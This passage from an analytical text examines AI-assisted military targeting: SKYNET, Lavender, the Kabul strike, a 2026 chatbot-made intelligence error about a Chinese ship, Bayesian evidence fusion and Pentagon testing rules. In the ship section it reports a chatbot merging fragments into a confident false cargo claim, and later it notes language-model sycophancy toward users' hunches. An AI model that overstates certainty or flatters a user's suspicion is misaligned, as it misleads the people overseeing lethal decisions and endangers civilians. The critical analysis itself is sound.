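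The analysts then ran the software on all 55 million phones. Among the 500 highest scores they found 21 phones that the NSA was already monitoring, compared with the 0.64 they would expect in a random 500. They took this as a sign that the method was working. The software had clearly found phones that interested the agency, but their users were not necessarily couriers, and the other 479 phones might have belonged to undiscovered couriers, lorry drivers or anyone else who travelled a lot.

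Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. The slide lists his employer, so the analysts knew where he worked, and it also describes him as a member of al-Qaeda. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, he "absolutely" denied being a member. Whether or not he was, a journalist's job can closely fit a courier's pattern, because a reporter who covers militants visits the same towns as their couriers and meets some of the same people.

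It is disputed whether SKYNET's output ever led to a strike. *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) argued that it might have. In Benton's summary of the article, the main support for this claim is a 2014 remark by a former director of both the NSA and the CIA that "we kill people based on metadata". The remark shows that metadata contributed to killings, but it doesn't connect them to SKYNET. The slides describe preliminary research and contain no list of strikes. The NSA could also have wanted the names of couriers in order to follow them, since they might lead to their superiors, rather than to kill them.

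Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American whose lawyer says the United States was trying to kill him, sued the government. SPYSCAPE reports that the government invoked state secrets and the judge dismissed the case, which left the facts untested. The NSA did not respond when SPYSCAPE asked whether it still used the program. There is good evidence that the NSA built the ranking, but no public evidence ties a particular death to it, so the "thousands" in the 2016 headline is speculation.

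### Lavender's 37,000 names

Lavender, an Israeli system for finding members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, was used much closer to the decision to attack. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, notes that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

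A person who had worked with the data science team said the training examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the software was learning to label people "Hamas operative" because their phone data resembled a government employee's. Officers also changed the threshold. B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that a looser definition of an operative brought in police and civil defence staff. So 37,000 was the length of the list at one setting, and it doesn't measure how many militants there were.

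According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. The staff judged that 90% of the sample were affiliated with Hamas.

Because the staff sampled people whom the system had already flagged, 90% is an estimate of precision. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no such affiliation. If "several hundred" meant a sample of 300, sampling error alone would put the number between about 2,400 and 5,000, and other uncertainties are larger.

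Precision depends on the threshold, and no published account gives the one the staff tested. Suppose the list had 20,000 names when the staff checked it, 90% of them members, and the army later lowered the threshold and added 17,000 names, 60% of them members. Precision over the whole list would then be 76%, but people could still accurately cite 90% as the result of the original check.

The staff also had no independent ground truth. They checked Lavender's identifications against the intelligence files, so a man whom an informant had wrongly named as a member would count as correctly identified. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, and if that included ministry employees, some of the 90% weren't lawful targets either.

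The 10% is a different measure from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-members who were wrongly flagged. Gaza had more than two million non-members, so wrongly flagging 3,700 of them gives a rate of about 0.16%. But if nearly all those flagged were adult men, who make up roughly a quarter of the population, the rate among adult male non-members was closer to 0.7%, or about one in 150.

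The share of civilians among the dead could be much higher than the 10% error rate. One officer, A., described a typical calculation as one operative and ten civilians in a house. If 100 such strikes killed everyone at home and Lavender had correctly identified 90 of the 100 targets, 90 of the 1,100 dead, about 8%, would be operatives. Bystanders would make up most of the dead even if every identification were correct. The officers said that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. The military says it assesses the expected harm for each target individually and does not attack when that harm would be excessive.

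### Following the phone home

Once the army had marked a person, it used other software to track them. +972 Magazine reports that one such tool, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person entered the family house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does this but couldn't confirm further technical details.

The tool can add errors of its own. Human Rights Watch argues that neither phone mast records nor GPS data alone is accurate enough to place a particular person in a particular building. The phone may be there while the target is elsewhere, or he may leave before the bomb arrives. The officers said that strikes sometimes destroyed a house when the target wasn't inside, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was there.

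Tracking also can't correct an error about who owns the phone. If Lavender flagged a handset because of its previous owner, "Where's Daddy?" would follow the same handset to the new owner's home. An officer might take the alert as confirmation because a second system had produced the same name, but both systems would be relying on the same wrong assumption.

### The denial and the 20 seconds

In a statement to The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using AI that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

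The military's denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said in public. In the 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch examined, Unit 8200's head of data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, so it remains possible that the military was describing something else.

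A directive can require a careful check that officers don't carry out. B., an officer, told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, enough to hear whether the voice on the phone was a man's, since the armed groups had no female fighters. This check would detect that a target had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had passed it to his brother.

A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, gives a more mixed picture. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) reports that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Lavender and a companion system that mostly proposed buildings. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction. Two people said the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier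 said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the target only had to be male.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the account of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect", citing Dwoskin's report, in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, their experiment on how West Point cadets treat machine advice. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. Dwoskin's report supports their doubt about the reviews if the account means that every review took seconds, but not if it means that some did, because the report also includes the male-only check. They also write that the controversy is outside their paper's scope, so the footnote shouldn't count as a separate investigation.

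Practice most likely varied with the unit and the week. Even +972 Magazine's sources disagree on timing. One, E., said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, while others said that the army approved wide use of Lavender's list at about the same time. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how many of those attacks followed a short check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

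Some officers defended the system. One argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior fighter, so it has to accept a margin of error. B. said that he trusted a statistical system far more than a soldier grieving for a friend killed two days earlier. His argument is serious, because grief and anger do distort judgement. But the system also depended on the judgement of people, who chose its training examples and lowered its threshold in the same weeks and under the same pressure.

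### When people make the same inference

Analysts were judging strangers by their behaviour long before Lavender. From about 2008 the United States carried out signature strikes in Pakistan, and later in Yemen, attacking people whose names it did not know but who behaved like militants, for example by gathering at a suspected training camp. A signature works much like a set of features with a cut-off, except that it is in an analyst's head or a classified manual. It has the same weakness, which is that civilians can match it too. In areas where many civilian men carry rifles, a truck full of armed men matches the signature whether or not they are militants.

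The best documented error of this kind happened in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation. After a deadly attack at the airport, a strike cell in Qatar was trying to prevent another. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the cell wrongly identified an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, as a threat and followed his car around the city. The surveillance lasted eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021). A drone then fired a missile at the car, a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children. The youngest was two, according to CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

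Ahmadi worked for an American humanitarian organisation. His job gave him reasons to drive around a city and make several stops, as planning an attack would. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that the Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, attributed the strike to "execution errors" combined with "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the cell suspected Ahmadi, an ordinary stop could look like part of a plot, and watching him for longer could make the analysts more confident but no more accurate.

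They also missed evidence that didn't fit. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports Said's finding of evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study data that the cell had to judge in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. That is a fair defence of the individuals, but the cell still got the identification wrong after eight hours on one man, well over a thousand times the 20 seconds that B. described.

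Said also advised against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from a case he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees and argues that his own account raises questions about the methods behind the whole programme. The time pressure in Kabul was certainly unusual, but the failure lay in inferring hostile intent from a stranger's movements, which is not unusual in drone strikes.

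The Pentagon maintained for weeks that the mission had succeeded. It called the strike a "tragic mistake" on 17 September, after an internal review found that it had killed no members of Islamic State (Michigan Public, 2021). The strike hit a capital city, where reporters could visit the house and talk to the family. Signature strikes mostly hit remote areas where few reporters could do the same, and the United States has never published the share that killed the wrong people. Without that number, nobody can say whether Lavender's reported 10% was better or worse than human analysts' rate.

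## Acting on incomplete evidence

The cell that followed Zemari Ahmadi's car across Kabul had hours of video and still had to guess what he intended. Evidence for a strike usually arrives in pieces of uneven quality. Someone has to combine the pieces, then decide whether together they are enough to act on. Each step has a short mathematical rule, and most of the problems come from the numbers people put into these rules.

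### Following one truck

Tracking software combines evidence each time a new sensor measurement arrives. Its standard tool is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter predicts where an object should be, compares the prediction with the latest measurement, and estimates a position between the two.

Suppose software is following a truck along a straight road. From the truck's last position and speed, it predicts that the truck is now 1,000 metres past a junction, with a variance of 100. Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error is its square root, 10 metres. A radar reading then puts the truck at 1,020 metres with a variance of 25, a typical error of 5 metres. The filter gives the reading this weight:

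K = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

The new estimate is 1,000 + 0.8 × 20 = 1,016 metres. Its variance is (1 - 0.8) × 100 = 20, which is lower than the variance of either the prediction or the reading.

The weight of 0.8 gives the blended estimate the smallest possible variance. If the two errors are independent, a blend with weight K on the radar has a variance of (1 - K)² × 100 + K² × 25. That is about 31 for an even split, 25 for the radar alone, and 20 for a weight of 0.8. For the next second, the filter uses the truck's speed to move the estimate forward and adds some variance, say 80, because the driver may brake or accelerate. This brings the variance back to 100, and the cycle repeats.

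The new variance does not depend on the reading. If the radar had put the truck at 1,200 metres, the filter would have estimated 1,160 metres and still given a variance of 20, although a gap of 200 metres almost certainly means something is wrong. Trackers therefore use a gate, a limit on how far a reading may be from the prediction. The typical gap here is the square root of 125, about 11 metres, so a gate of three times that would exclude any reading more than about 34 metres from the prediction.

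Tracks usually fail when the readings stop. If the truck drives under trees, the filter keeps predicting and the variance grows by 80 every second. After ten seconds the variance is 820, and the gate extends 87 metres in each direction. If no reading appears inside the gate for long enough, the software drops the track. If a different truck appears inside the gate, the software may attach the track to that truck instead.

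Suppose the truck was a missile launcher that stopped under the trees, and a lorry came out the other side at about the right moment. The lorry's readings fit the predictions, so the variance is back near 20 within a few seconds. That figure correctly describes the uncertainty in the lorry's position, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty about which vehicle came out.

Some trackers keep both possibilities open, with one track for the lorry and another for a launcher still under the trees. Ten such ambiguities produce 1,024 combinations, so the software has to discard the unlikely ones. It also helps to estimate certainty about the vehicle's identity separately from certainty about its position. If there is a 5% chance at each junction that the label switches to another vehicle, the chance that it has never switched is 77% after five junctions, however precise the position estimate is.

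### Two reports, or the same report twice

Bayes' rule does for identity what the Kalman filter does for position. (The filter is in fact a special case of it, for errors that follow a bell curve.) The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose one vehicle in ten in an area is a launcher, so the odds that any one vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 9. A source reports "launcher" for 80% of launchers and 4% of other vehicles, a likelihood ratio of 20. One such report raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%.

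Counting vehicles gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers. The source correctly reports 80 of them as launchers and wrongly reports 36 of the other 900, so 80 of the 116 vehicles it reports, or 69%, are launchers.

A second report that is equally good and independent multiplies the odds by 20 again, which raises them to 400 to 9, a probability of 98%. But if the second report is a copy of the first, it was certain to agree whether or not the vehicle was a launcher, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 69%. An officer who counts the copy as a second source will think the chance of error is 2% when it is 31%.

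Partial copying weakens the second source's evidence nearly as much as full copying. If the second source repeats the first half the time and makes its own judgement the other half, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7, and the probability rises to 79%. Sources can also share an error without copying, as when two drones film the same inflatable decoy and both identify it as a real target.

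The same formula applies to evidence against a claim. If a second independent source looks at the vehicle and does not report a launcher, the probability falls from 69% to 32%.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four people familiar with it told them that armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found that the report was wrong. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

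The uncertainty about the ship's cargo disappeared in stages. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the system combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases, but the Indian Express writes that the analyst supplied both. An analyst might not know which intercept an answer depended on if the system chose the inputs, but could at least list them after choosing them personally. In both accounts, the chatbot turned fragments of differing reliability into a single wrong statement about the cargo.

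The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Reformatting adds no evidence, so it should not have changed anyone's confidence. But Ynetnews points out that decision-makers are used to relying on documents in that format. Thorne writes in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* that repackaging an error in this way gives it unearned authority.

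The report then circulated, and commanders treated it as accurate. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes it as formatted like any other. Officials realized only when they re-examined the report that a chatbot had produced its contents, so it evidently didn't make its origin plain. By then, planning had removed any remaining doubt, because commanders must either launch a boarding party or not, however uncertain the evidence is.

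Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence needed to be. Suppose, for illustration, that one such ship in 1,000 carried nuclear components. A report with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the probability to about 2%. Raising it to 95% would take a ratio of about 19,000. The real starting probability may have been higher, because somebody already had a reason to look at this ship's manifest. Even so, a surprising claim about a merchant ship needed much better support than an ordinary one.

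In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to report the uncertainty behind their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

It is unclear how the error was discovered. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, while Keating writes that CNN's report leaves the question open. The discovery is mildly reassuring only if it came from a routine check rather than someone who happened to be curious, and even then the check came very late. The Maritime Executive calls the outcome "merely a misuse of resources", which is fair for this one ship, but it also reports the sources' claim that similar errors had happened before.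 According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, the Pentagon said that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

*Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) and half a dozen other articles all repeat one person's remark to CNN that the report "almost started a war". The number of articles doesn't make the story of the episode more likely to be true. That story rests on the four people CNN spoke to, who may have learned about the episode from one another or from the same briefing.

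### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when its satellite system showed a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, because five would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. In Bayesian terms, he asked how probable this warning would be if the attack were real.

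Some made-up numbers show how much that question can matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 10,000, the satellites would detect 95% of attacks, and they gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. A warning alone would then raise the probability of an attack to about 9%. Suppose also that 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Such a small number would then be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, and the probability of an attack would fall to about 0.2%.

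The four later warnings added little evidence because they came from the same satellites under the same sunlight. Someone who counted all five warnings as independent would have become practically certain of an attack.

Petrov's reasoning could have failed because it depended on an assumption about American plans. A small opening strike on Soviet command posts might have looked much like what he saw. He is famous because he was right, so his case doesn't show how often such judgements succeed. Keating suggests that people who want a human to make the final decision are picturing someone like Petrov. But Petrov could see how many missiles the system was reporting and knew how far to trust it. The commanders preparing to board the Chinese ship seem to have had a conclusion with little detail they could compare with what a real shipment would look like.

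### Finding support for a hunch

Andrew Moore has warned about the opposite habit of starting with a suspicion and collecting whatever agrees with it. Moore founded Lovelace AI after leading Google Cloud's AI division, and he was the first AI adviser to US Central Command, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Lovelace AI Founder Andrew Moore to Assist US Central Command*. Young Journalists Club's *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی برای فرضیات* relays an example from an autumn 2026 interview with him. This account is second-hand and partisan, as the outlet is linked to the Iranian state and has an obvious interest in making American targeting look careless.

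In the example, someone in the military is suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. He asks the software for evidence that supports this idea instead of testing it. The software returns 15,000 supporting items within seconds, but the house may still be the wrong one.

In its own commentary, Young Journalists Club adds that this can happen without the software inventing anything, and that many of the items may go back to a single source. The point is correct, whatever the outlet's motives. If each item is only 0.1% more probable when the house is military than when it isn't, treating all 15,000 as independent gives a combined likelihood ratio of 1.001^15,000, or about three million.

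The useful ratio compares how often the whole search would produce the same result for military houses and for ordinary ones. With enough phone records, video and intercepts, software can probably find thousands of suspicious items about almost any house in a war zone. If such a search would produce 15,000 items for 95% of military houses and 90% of ordinary ones, the ratio is 1.06, and that result would raise the probability that a house is military from 10% to 10.5%.

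An analyst can test for this by running the same search on 100 similar houses that nobody suspects. If most of those searches also return thousands of items, the first result means very little. The analyst can also look for what should be visible if the suspicion were true, such as armed men coming and going. According to the outlet, Moore wants users to be able to inspect the chain of evidence and weigh independent sources before the final decision.

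Language models may make the problem worse through sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user. Manson, the Bloomberg reporter, said on the programme GZERO World that the US military knows about this weakness but does not yet have sufficient fixes. The problem in Moore's example would arise even without sycophancy, because the user has asked for only one side of the evidence. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) argues that worse human judgement is a deeper danger than autonomous weapons.

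### How sure is sure enough

Even when the evidence is sound and the stated probability is accurate, a commander still has to decide whether 69% or 98% is high enough to act on, and a model's good record does not answer that question. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, examines how a commander can know whether it is prudent to act on a model's output. It warns that control problems can worsen as models improve, partly because the people monitoring them become less attentive and less skilled.

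Decision theory answers with costs. Let p be the probability that the target is real, F the cost of a wrongful strike, and M the cost of missing a real target. A strike is wrong with probability 1 - p, so its expected cost is (1 - p)F. Holding fire is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Striking has the lower expected cost when (1 - p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

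The threshold for striking depends only on how bad a wrongful strike is relative to a missed target. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

| Cost of a wrongful strike, compared with a missed target | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 20 times | 95% |
| 100 times | 99% |

At the 95% threshold, one report about the launcher is not enough evidence to attack, but two independent reports are. If the second report is a copy of the first, the evidence is still insufficient, but an officer who doesn't know about the copying will attack.

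The simple rule leaves out harm to bystanders, such as a family living upstairs, which a strike causes even when the target is real. If that harm is C in every case, the threshold becomes (F + C) / (F + M). It reaches 100% when C equals M, and if C is greater than M, no amount of certainty about the target can justify the strike.

Someone also has to choose the values of F and M, which no formula can supply. Missing a launcher that will fire on a town tonight does far more harm than missing one in storage, so the threshold can reasonably differ between them. But the rule does not justify lowering the threshold on days when targets ran short, as the Israeli officer B. described. The officers did this to meet a quota, and a shortage of targets changes neither the harm of killing the wrong man nor the danger that a particular junior fighter poses.

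### Waiting for another look

Commanders can often keep watching a target and decide later whether to strike it. The value of waiting depends on what they expect to learn and what they may lose in the meantime.

In the launcher example, where the probability is 98%, F is 20 and M is 1, striking now has an expected loss of 0.44. The commander could instead wait for a third source, as good as the first two, to look. If it also reported a launcher, the commander would strike with more confidence. If it didn't, the probability would fall to 90%, below the threshold, and the commander would hold fire. This plan has an expected loss of 0.21, about half that of striking immediately, and most of it comes from real launchers that the third source would fail to report.

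The plan assumes that the launcher stays put. If it might drive off during the wait, the commander has to weigh the chance of losing it against the benefit of the extra look. With these numbers, waiting is better only if that chance is below about 30%.

The choice is easier at 69%, because the evidence is too weak for a strike. The commander would otherwise leave the vehicle alone, so he or she doesn't give up a chance to attack by waiting. Another look uses drone time and may put a crew at risk, but apart from that it can only help.

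Checking a suspicion is useful only if some possible result would change the decision. For this reason, rereading the phone records that produced the suspicion is usually useless. The eight hours of surveillance in Kabul could have changed the decision only if the people watching had been ready to accept an innocent explanation.

Waiting can also weaken the evidence that a commander already has. The two reports that gave the 98% probability were about one particular vehicle. If it drives through a junction where there is a 5% chance that the tracker swaps it with a harmless lorry, the probability that the vehicle on the screen is a launcher drops to about 93%. This is below the threshold, and the map may not show that anything has changed.

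### What the law requires in doubt

The laws of war deal with the same problem without using numbers. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, attackers must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52 requires them to presume that places normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not being used for military action if there is doubt.

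Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, although much of it binds them as customary law. How far that customary law includes the presumption in cases of doubt has been disputed. The Pentagon rejected the presumption as a customary rule in its manual until 2023, when it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

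None of these texts defines how much doubt is enough to trigger the presumption. If any doubt were enough, nobody could lawfully attack anything beyond plain view, while a threshold of overwhelming doubt would protect hardly anyone. When Britain ratified the protocol, it said that the rule on persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after a proper assessment. Slight doubt is therefore not enough on Britain's reading, but officers must still judge for themselves what counts as substantial.

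The best argument for a numerical standard is that people can interpret a verbal one differently without knowing it. Two officers who both require "reasonable certainty" may be applying 70% and 95%. Software that flags people has a numerical threshold anyway, and if the rules don't set it, an engineer or a commander will set it in private. A stated figure also makes the expected errors visible. If an army carried out 1,000 strikes, each with exactly a 95% chance of having the right target, about 50 would hit the wrong one, and a government that approved the figure would have to defend those errors in advance. Investigators could later compare the promised error rate with the real one.

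Critics usually object that nobody has a real probability to put into the rule. A classifier's score becomes a probability only after testing against known outcomes, and an intelligence report may have no measured error rate. An officer under pressure could also inflate an estimate to meet the required 95%. This is a serious practical problem, but the vague standard doesn't solve it, because an officer who can't estimate the chance of error has no better basis for declaring himself reasonably certain.

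An objection that is harder to answer is that a purely numerical rule can't require evidence about the individual target. Suppose 96% of the men in a fortified village are fighters. Every man there, including the 4% who are farmers, passes a 95% test before anyone has learned anything about him as an individual. Many people, and probably most lawyers, would say that an attacker needs evidence about the particular man.

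The cost-based rule can also conflict with the presumption. If missing a target would be four times as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold falls to 20%, and following the rule can mean killing someone who is probably a civilian. The law allows commanders to weigh military advantage against incidental harm to bystanders, but not to attack a person they believe to be a civilian because killing him would be very valuable if he turned out to be an enemy commander. Any lawful threshold therefore needs a minimum that does not depend on M, and that minimum must surely be higher than 50%.

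A confidence threshold is most defensible as a minimum that an attack must reach before anyone considers it further. Reaching it would not fulfill the duty under Article 57. If an officer is 96% sure and has a drone overhead that could check the back of the truck in two minutes at no risk, the check is feasible, and the officer has to make it.

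## How systems and their opponents adapt

The error rates and probabilities in the earlier examples hold only while the software and the enemy stay as they were when those figures were measured. Adaptation is a change in what a system does in response to new information about its surroundings or opponent. It can happen during an engagement, between engagements, or continuously as the software learns in use. Each type of adaptation changes different things, so how far an earlier test still applies depends on the type.

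### Three speeds of adaptation

Within an engagement, the program is fixed and only its inputs change. A Kalman filter tracking a truck down a road revises its estimate every second but always uses the same formula. A radar threshold that rises with the noise works the same way, and so does homing. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target, could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing the radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A human operator still flew most of the mission.

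People adapt these systems between engagements by changing the thresholds, the training data or the weights. Examples include the overnight retraining on the Russian column near Kyiv and the lowering of Lavender's threshold on days when targets ran short.

In continuous learning, the software changes its own weights while in use.

| Speed | What changes | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an engagement | Inputs and estimates | Homing on a chosen vehicle after the link fails | In service |
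| Between engagements | Thresholds, data or weights, changed by people | Retraining a detector for snow | In service |
| Continuous learning | Weights, changed by the software itself | A radar that learns which frequencies a jammer leaves free | Research, with no public proof of use in a fielded weapon |

Electronic warfare is secretive enough that the last row could be out of date, though it probably isn't for drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) lists terminal guidance and image recognition among the narrow tasks for which a trained model needs little processing power or memory. Running such a model takes far less computing than training it, so a cheap drone can carry a trained model but would struggle to improve it, and the drone explodes before it can learn much from the result.

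Even with better hardware, a thousand drones that each learned from their own flights would soon be running a thousand different programs, none of them tested. The enemy could also influence what the drones learned. Suppose software monitors a road and raises an alarm when traffic exceeds one and a half times the average. Ten vehicles pass on a normal night, so the alarm level is 15. Each morning the software updates the average, giving 10% of the weight to the night before. If the enemy sends 14 vehicles a night, no alarm sounds, and after 20 nights the average is 13.5 and the alarm level is just over 20, so the enemy can send 20 vehicles without setting it off. Egypt did something similar to human analysts in 1973, when repeated exercises and mobilisations made its real preparations for war look routine.

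A fixed program avoids that problem, but the situation can still change after a person approves the attack. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The drones could search the area for individual tanks, but nobody would have confirmed that these were the ones the commander had approved as targets.

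### Retraining a detector

An army that wants its launcher detector to work in snow first collects footage of snowy roads. If staff save only the clips in which the old detector flagged something, the new training set will leave out the launchers it missed, so they also need a random sample of clips without flags. Strike footage is also skewed, since it shows only what somebody chose to attack.

People then label the footage. Ten minutes of video contains 18,000 frames, but if the drone was following one launcher, they all show the same vehicle in the same light. Footage of 50 launchers in different places would be much more useful, even with far fewer frames.

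Engineers usually retrain a network from its existing weights, which is faster than starting again. They mix old images with the new ones because a network retrained only on images of snow can get worse at recognizing objects in desert images, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Next, testers run the old and new versions on labelled footage that was not used in training, preferably from other roads and other days. If the new version passes, staff copy it to every drone or server, record which machine has which version, and keep the old one in case they need to restore it. A drone may need a compressed copy of the network, which needs its own test because it can make slightly different mistakes.

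The test results might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Class | Test images | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Tank | 100 | 90 | 91 |
| Lorry | 700 | 665 | 672 |
| Bus | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 905 | 918 |

Overall accuracy has risen from 90.5% to 91.8%, and the detector now finds far more launchers. But it misclassifies three times as many buses as before. All the classes share the same weights, so an adjustment for one affects the others. If the new footage contained many snow-covered launchers and hardly any buses, the network may have learned to classify long white shapes as launchers.

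If the 20 additional mistakes are all buses labelled as launchers, on a road with ten launchers and 100 buses the update will find two or three more launchers and add 20 false alarms. Someone who saw only the bottom row would approve the update. A test set with ten buses instead of 100 might not reveal the problem either, because an increase from one mistake to three could easily be chance.

Retraining can also change the false-alarm rate even when the threshold stays the same, so testers have to measure the rate again.

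### What the Pentagon requires after a change

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force.

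That text requires the Pentagon to keep collecting data after a weapon's initial operational tests. Any later change to the weapon must undergo "appropriate" testing, using automated tools wherever feasible, to check that it has not degraded critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing. New enemy behaviour can therefore trigger a test even if the software has not changed.

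An autonomous weapon can require a new senior review when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Three senior officials must then approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Adding snow images to the training data for a weapon's launcher detector would certainly require testing but might not require a senior review. Retraining the same weapon to attack lorries would very likely require both.

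A drone that homes only on targets chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs the testing but not the senior review. The directive covers only weapon systems. On a plain reading, that excludes Maven, so the directive would not have required a new test when Palantir replaced Claude there. CSIS argues for treating the whole targeting cycle as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

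Even for weapons, much depends on what counts as a "critical safety feature". An updated drone could still obey an abort command but misread 20 more buses than before. The directive's definition of failure covers unintended engagements, so testers have good reason to include these errors, but it sets no limit on how much worse the system may become at recognizing any one class of object.

It is unclear how well the Pentagon follows such rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the answers,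 and ten are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department.

The Pentagon's independent test office also oversees only a small share of the newest weapons. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. The directive still requires testing for any of the other programmes that involve autonomy, but their developers face less outside scrutiny. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the Pentagon's approach, says the department has sharply cut its testing of major weapons.

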